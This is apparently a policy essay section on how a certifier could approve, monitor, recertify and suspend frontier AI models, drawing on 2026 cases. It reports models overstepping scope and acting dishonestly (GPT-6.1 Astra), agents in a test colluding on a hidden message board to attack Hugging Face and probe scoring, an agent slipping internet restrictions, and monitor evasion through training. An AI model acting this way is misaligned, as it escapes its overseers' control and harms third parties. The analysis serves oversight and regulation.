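A developer can need two cards for one set of weights. Anthropic would have needed one for Fable 5 and another for Mythos 5, which was not designed to be "safe for general use", according to *Behold Mythos!*.

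### Three decisions that developers made themselves

Developers made several such decisions in 2026 without a certifier, and their reasons suggest what a certifier would need. The first concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. According to its system card, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

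Anthropic's written policy didn't require this restriction, according to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons. The company rated catastrophic risk as low, and the model had not crossed the policy's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or automated AI research. A certifier that only checked the model against that policy would have had to approve general release. To reach Anthropic's decision, it would have needed either a condition on cyberattacks or a general power to act on dangers its conditions didn't cover. It would also have needed the legal power to approve release to only some users.

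When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted both who could use the model and which functions they could use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

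Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the underlying computer.

OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model to other customers in stages, beginning with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, so the safeguards cause the same kind of harm as a wrong refusal, on a smaller scale.

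A certifier would have needed evidence that the withheld functions were inaccessible. They are still in the weights, and refusals, classifiers and account checks together keep most customers from using them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and there were no other safeguards, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. The certifier would therefore have to test all the safeguards together.

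It would also have needed outside tests of whether Astra stayed in scope, because a certifier with only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem nearly solved. OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby. Sol had tried to reach such targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside projects far more often than Sol did. Both organisations had disabled safeguards, so the difference between their results probably came from the scenarios.

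The third decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest and more likely to overstep. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

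S1 alone might not have stopped this model, because a model can be worse than its predecessor and still meet a fixed limit. The certifier would have needed a second condition, that a new model must not overstep much more often than the one it replaces. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra about 0.6 times per 1,000 simulated tasks. To test for a doubling of that rate, with a 90% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 41,000 tasks for each model. The certifier would also have needed a separate condition on honesty, since S1 counts only the model's actions, not what it tells its user about them.

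In a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. A certifier can leave most of this trade-off to the market, because customers will notice a lazy model. But a model that asks permission too often could also be unsafe if operators get used to clicking "approve" without reading the requests.

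### When the approved model changes

A certificate covers a particular model with particular tools and safeguards, and developers change all of these after release. The certifier can require full recertification, have the developer repeat a sample of the tests, or approve some changes in advance. Different changes call for different treatment:

| Change | What it could invalidate | Suitable treatment |
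|---|---|---|
| Large further training, or a new model | Almost all the test results | Full recertification, reusing whatever still applies |
| Fine-tuning to block a new jailbreak | The S1 result, if behaviour shifts elsewhere | Release the fix at once, notify the certifier and repeat a sample |
| A new tool, such as email | The S2 argument, because email may bypass the filter | Approval before use, for the conditions affected |
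| A routine update to the filter | The filter's measured failure rate | Approval in advance, with set tests |
| A better elicitation method | Low scores on capability tests | Repeat those tests and change the card if necessary |

Better elicitation is unusual because the model stays the same. If somebody publishes new software that helps it plan, for example, the model can do things that its tests had suggested it couldn't. *Certified Safe* proposes periodic tests using the most advanced elicitation available.

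When a developer changes a released model, Salvador would normally let the model stay in use while the developer repeats a sample of the tests. The size of the sample would depend on the change. This is reasonable for urgent repairs, because having to pause a model until each repair passed a full review would discourage developers from making them.

However, a small random sample could easily miss the experiments that the change affected, just as it could miss falsified ones. The certifier should first choose the experiments that the change is most likely to affect, then add some at random. Fixed tests are good at finding where a new version has got worse but cover only known risks and selected settings, as OpenAI acknowledges in an article summarised by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. The company combines these tests with records of real use and AI agents that search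 for new failures.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model starts with 0.3 failures per 1,000 tasks and each update raises the rate by 10%. No developer would notice a 10% rise in a test of 6,300 tasks, but the thirteenth update would push the rate above the limit in S1. Developers should therefore compare each version with the one that the certifier approved, as well as with the previous version.

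The nearest model for approving changes in advance is the FDA's predetermined change control plan. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such a plan along with a medical device. In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

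A plan for the S2 example might let the developer update the filter every week if the new version stopped every one of 300 fresh attempts to get past it. If any got through, the developer would keep the old version and tell the certifier.

Such plans suit medical software because it usually performs one task, such as finding tumours in scans, and doctors can check its answers against known cases. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and further training can affect any of them. Approval in advance would therefore work much better for filters and classifiers than for the model itself. Even a new safeguard can have side effects. For example, training a model until its monitor stops flagging it may only teach the model to hide the signs the monitor detects.

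### Five models in 111 days

*Certified Safe* assumes that a developer releases a new generation of model every one to two years. Anthropic released five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026, not counting Mythos 5. The table shows when a 30-day review would have had to start for each model to keep its release date. For Opus 5, the table uses 24 July, the date of the ARC Prize Foundation's test results. 9to5Mac, Reuters and ASCII.jp reported the last three launches.

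| Model | Release | Review starts | Overlap with other Anthropic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 May | None |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 June | None |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 2 August | 9 days with Opus 5.5, 3 with Sonnet 5.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 23 August | 9 days with Fable 5.1, 24 with Sonnet 5.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 29 August | 3 days with Fable 5.1, 24 with Opus 5.5 |

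A certifier with one team assigned to Anthropic would have kept up until the end of August. The team would then have had to finish reviewing Fable 5.1 before starting on Opus 5.5, which would have delayed Opus 5.5 by nine days and Sonnet 5.5 by 33 days. If each review took 60 days, every model's review would have overlapped with the next.

Other developers would have added to the certifier's workload. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Within a week after the Sol and Luna releases, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the company's pace as breakneck. The certifier would have had six models from two companies under review on 30 August. Thirty days per review is also optimistic, since two of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's arguments took longer.

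With enough teams, the reviews could run at the same time. If developers submitted models only when the models were ready for release, each would be released 30 days late, but the gaps between releases would stay the same. The damage to competition would therefore come mainly from queues, or from rivals in countries without certification.

Reusing earlier arguments would shorten the queues. Suppose 12 of the 30 days go on things that don't change between one developer's models, such as the security of its sites, the design of its filter and the accuracy of its scoring software. The first review would take 30 days and each later one 18, so the five would need 102 days of work instead of 150. With one team, Opus 5.5 would have been on time and Sonnet 5.5 only 12 days late. (The split is invented.)

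The developer would still have to repeat the S1 test and the attempts to get past the filter for each model, because a more capable model might find a way that its predecessor missed. Reuse also carries a risk, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA approved the plane, with its new MCAS software, as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. A developer that wants to reuse an argument should have to list everything that has changed since the certifier accepted it and explain why the argument still holds.

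### Suspension, withdrawal and published weights

A suspension stops a model's use while the certifier investigates, and a withdrawal ends the certificate. Neither should require the certifier to meet a court's standard of proof. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, the FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. An AI certifier should need a specific and credible reason to suspend a model, and the developer should then have to show that it has fixed the problem.

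The certifier can set some triggers in advance. A model exactly at the limit of S2 that handled 100 million tasks a year would cause about 83 incidents a month that reach third parties. Chance alone would produce 100 or more in a month less than 5% of the time, so 100 reported incidents would be a good reason to suspend the model or reduce its use. Many incidents would go unreported, which is a reason to set the trigger lower.

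A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But a sudden stop can also do harm if customers depend on the model for hospital records or security work. The certifier could avoid some of this harm by suspending only one tool, or by letting the developer return customers to an earlier certified version.

A certifier cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous sulfanilamide medicine, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. This was possible because the medicine was in bottles that could be found and that nobody could copy. A regulator can make a developer take down its own copy of published weights, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using them and pass them on.

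OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution in July 2025, when it postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. It released the model that August.

A certifier should treat publishing weights as a separate kind of deployment with a stricter test. The argument for S2 would fail as soon as the weights were published, just as it would if they were stolen. The developer would need to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even without its filter and after further training. The certifier could also require several months of use on the developer's own computers before publication, so that some unexpected problems appear while they can still be stopped.

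### When the harm comes before the release

Certification before release does not prevent harm that a model causes before its developer applies for a certificate. The clearest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents write exploits for software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

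A rule about release wouldn't have applied to these agents. According to Mint, many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

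OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous in the laboratory than it would have been with customers using it. Certification could make this problem worse, because it requires more tests of dangerous abilities, and testers often have to switch safeguards off for those tests.

The usual reply is to also require approval before training and before internal use. Belfield compares approval of large training runs with the approval that governments already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. In the schematic, a developer likewise needs authorisation before training. But a requirement for approval before internal use might not have applied to the agents in the July attack, which were taking a test, if it covered only models that staff use for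 their work. The rule would have to cover tests explicitly.

An early gate also needs different evidence, because before training there is no model to put through S1. The certifier can mainly check whether the developer could contain a model that misbehaved. It could have outsiders try to break out of the test environment, require a monitor that can stop every agent at once, and limit how agents communicate. Such checks might well have found the gaps the agents used, since outside testers found new ones at OpenAI in October.

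A developer runs thousands of experiments, too many for a certifier to approve individually. The certifier could instead approve the facility and set rules for each class of experiment, much as the FAA certifies factories separately from aircraft designs. The developer would need individual approval only for the riskiest tests, such as those that give many agents hacking tools with the safeguards off. This would still add a lot of work for a certifier that might already have six models waiting.

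After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back its largest run until 28 August. It now distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could cause serious cyber harm. The model could take unauthorised actions by itself, during development or after release, or people could use it to attack others. Better containment in the laboratory would reduce the first danger but do little about customers who want to misuse the model, most of whom get access only when the developer releases it.
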